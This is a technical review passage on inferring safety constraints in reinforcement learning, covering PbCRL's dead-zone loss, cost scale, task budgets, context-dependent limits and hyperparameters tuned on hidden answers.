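In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) learn the cost function and the budget together. A labeller compares pairs of trajectories and marks each trajectory as safe or unsafe. Their method, PbCRL, learns a cost $\hat C(\tau)$ for each trajectory, with zero as the dividing line between safe and unsafe, and then trains a policy whose average learned cost is at most zero.

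The labels don't determine that average. Suppose 90 of 100 trips have a true cost of 10 and the other ten have a true cost of 150. The average is 24, so a policy that produces such trips is over a budget of 20. A learner could rank and label every trip correctly by giving the 90 trips a cost of −1 and the other ten a cost of 2. Its average would then be −0.7, and it would wrongly accept the policy. If it gave those ten trips a cost of 10 instead, the average would be 0.1 and it would reject the policy.

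Li and colleagues deal with this by requiring unsafe trajectories to be clearly above the dividing line. With $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$, the training loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(-\hat C(\tau)\big)\ \text{for a safe trajectory},\qquad -\log\sigma\big(\hat C(\tau)-\delta\big)\ \text{for an unsafe one}.$$

The number $\delta$ sets the width of a "dead zone" above the line. The paper proves that this zone raises the learned cost of unsafe trajectories, but not that the increase is the right size. On a navigation task called Goal, where the true budget was 20, the policy's average cost was 28 with $\delta=0$, 18.5 with $\delta=1$ and 16.5 with $\delta=2$.

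PbCRL later adjusts $\delta$ so that the predicted share of unsafe trajectories matches the labelled share. In the printed formula, the predicted share does not depend directly on $\delta$, so the stated gradient step would leave $\delta$ unchanged. The code presumably uses a different update rule.

On all six simulated robot tasks, PbCRL's average cost was just under the true budget. On Goal, it earned almost the same reward as an agent trained on the true cost. PPO-BT, a version without the dead zone, went over budget on five of the six tasks.

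A third method, RLSF, was given the true budget of 20 and still did badly. On Goal, its policy had a true cost of 8 but a learned cost of about 90, and it earned only a quarter as much reward as PbCRL. The budget is useful only if the learned cost is on the same scale as the true cost.

In these tests a program supplied the labels using the true cost and budget, so the labeller needs the budget even though the learner does not receive it. Each method had 20,000 queries, which would take a person about 167 hours to answer at half a minute each. Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded only 40 demonstrations per task, although their learners performed worse.

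People also make mistakes, so Li and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels. They measured the distance between the learned and true cost distributions. On Goal, it rose from 17 with perfect labels to 37 with 10% noise and 83 with 30%. PPO-BT's distance was larger with perfect labels but about equal at 30% noise. In a driving task, the two methods' results were nearly the same at every noise level.

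A preliminary test also applied PbCRL to Llama-3.2-1B, a small open language model, using an existing dataset in which people had judged how helpful and how harmless other models' answers were. A second language model judged PbCRL's answers more harmless than the starting model's in 82% of cases, compared with 77% for an earlier method, Safe RLHF. This was not a test of ICRL, because the learner had human judgements instead of demonstrations and there was no hidden constraint to recover. Training for reward alone already achieved 61%, so the reward and the constraint conflicted less than they do on the robots.

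### One budget for every task

The budgets in those robot tests differed by task: 20 for Goal, 35 for Push and 40 for Button. Li and colleagues also tried a budget of 20 on all of them, and the rewards collapsed on Push and Button:

| Method | Push, budget 35 | Push, budget 20 | Button, budget 40 | Button, budget 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO-Lagrange with the true cost | 4.77 | 1.81 | 8.96 | 2.62 |
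| PbCRL | 3.20 | 1.77 | 8.73 | 1.78 |
| PPO-BT | 4.09 | 1.90 | 9.01 | 1.97 |
| RLSF | 1.07 | 0.73 | −2.01 | −2.73 |

The agent with the true cost lost 62% of its reward on Push and 71% on Button, so poor inference cannot explain the collapse. A learner could infer the cost function perfectly and still be nearly useless with the wrong budget.

Li and colleagues use the collapse to justify setting a separate budget for each task, since a budget that no method can work within does not distinguish good methods from bad ones. That is reasonable for a test, but in practice the people affected by a robot decide how many collisions they will accept, and current algorithms may handle their limit badly.

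### Limits that change or depend on something unseen

In both the benchmark paper and the survey, Liu and colleagues motivate the field with constraints that vary with time and context, but the hidden limits in the benchmark are constant.

Some context is visible to the learner. For example, if the inputs include traffic density, existing methods can use a neural network to represent a minimum gap between vehicles that depends on it, without any changes. The HighD experiment by Gaurav and colleagues, in which the inferred gap grew with speed, comes closest to testing this, but nobody knows the drivers' true rule.

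A benchmark designer could hide such a rule with the existing procedure. The cost function might return 1 for gaps below 15 metres in dense traffic and below 40 metres in sparse traffic. The informed agent would still have to drive well under this rule, which was the obstacle when Liu and colleagues tried a constant gap of 40 metres.

Constraints that depend on unrecorded context are harder to handle. Suppose a driver keeps a gap of at least 20 metres on dry roads and 50 metres in rain, and the recordings do not include the weather. As with the pooled car and lorry drivers, the learner infers the looser limit and then follows too closely in the rain. Splitting the data by driver does not help, because the same driver uses both limits. Multi-modal ICRL might sort the trips into two groups, but the agent would still have to work out which limit applies on each new trip, perhaps from the gaps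 that other drivers leave.

A learner can sometimes use the past to make up for what it cannot see. Fang and colleagues' Constraint Transformer uses a patient's history for this reason, though they had no true constraint to check it against. Papadopoulos and Vouros suggest a memory for a demonstrator whose habits change, which would work similarly, but they have not tested it.

Memory also matters when the rule concerns the past. A driver who must take a break every two hours breaks the rule by driving for three hours straight, even if the car's speed and position are normal. The survey mentions that a Transformer, a type of neural network that processes whole sequences, could assign a cost to an entire trajectory without adding up a cost for each step. Such a cost could express the rule about breaks, but the benchmark has no hidden constraint of that kind.

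### Settings tuned on the answer

Every method has settings that affect how much it forbids, such as thresholds, learning rates and penalties on large constraints. In a benchmark, a researcher can try several values and keep the one with the fewest violations, but an engineer who does not know the constraint cannot do this.

In some papers, the hidden answer influenced the settings. Papadopoulos and Vouros tuned their settings for a trade-off that includes the hidden cost. Papadimitriou and Brown chose margins that reproduced the spacing between their groups of trajectories, and in the experiments they took that spacing from the true rewards. A real user would have to supply the spacing, for example by judging that the step from bad to very bad is four times as large as the step from good to bad.

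Other cases are unclear. Li and colleagues use $\delta=1$. Of the four values they compared, it came closest to the true cost distribution, but they do not say whether they chose it before or after the comparison.

For the benchmark, Liu and colleagues used the same settings for all four methods. They took the learning rates for the robot tasks from Anwar and colleagues, and those for the driving tasks from CommonRoad-RL, a toolkit for training driving agents. This makes it unlikely that they tuned their own method, VICRL, more carefully than the others. It does not establish how the earlier researchers chose those rates, or whether they looked at true violations in doing so. The published configurations can show which values Liu and colleagues used, but not which ones anybody tried and rejected.

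Shah and colleagues call setting MOCI's stopping threshold arguably the most critical step, and cite an effective range from 0.01 to 2. Of the four thresholds they tried, a threshold of 2 falsely marked the fewest cells as forbidden, but a high threshold also misses more of the real constraints. Without the true map, an engineer can't count either kind of error. The engineer could hold back some demonstrations and check whether the inferred constraint permits them. This would show when a threshold makes the learner forbid too much, but a learner that forbids nothing would also pass.
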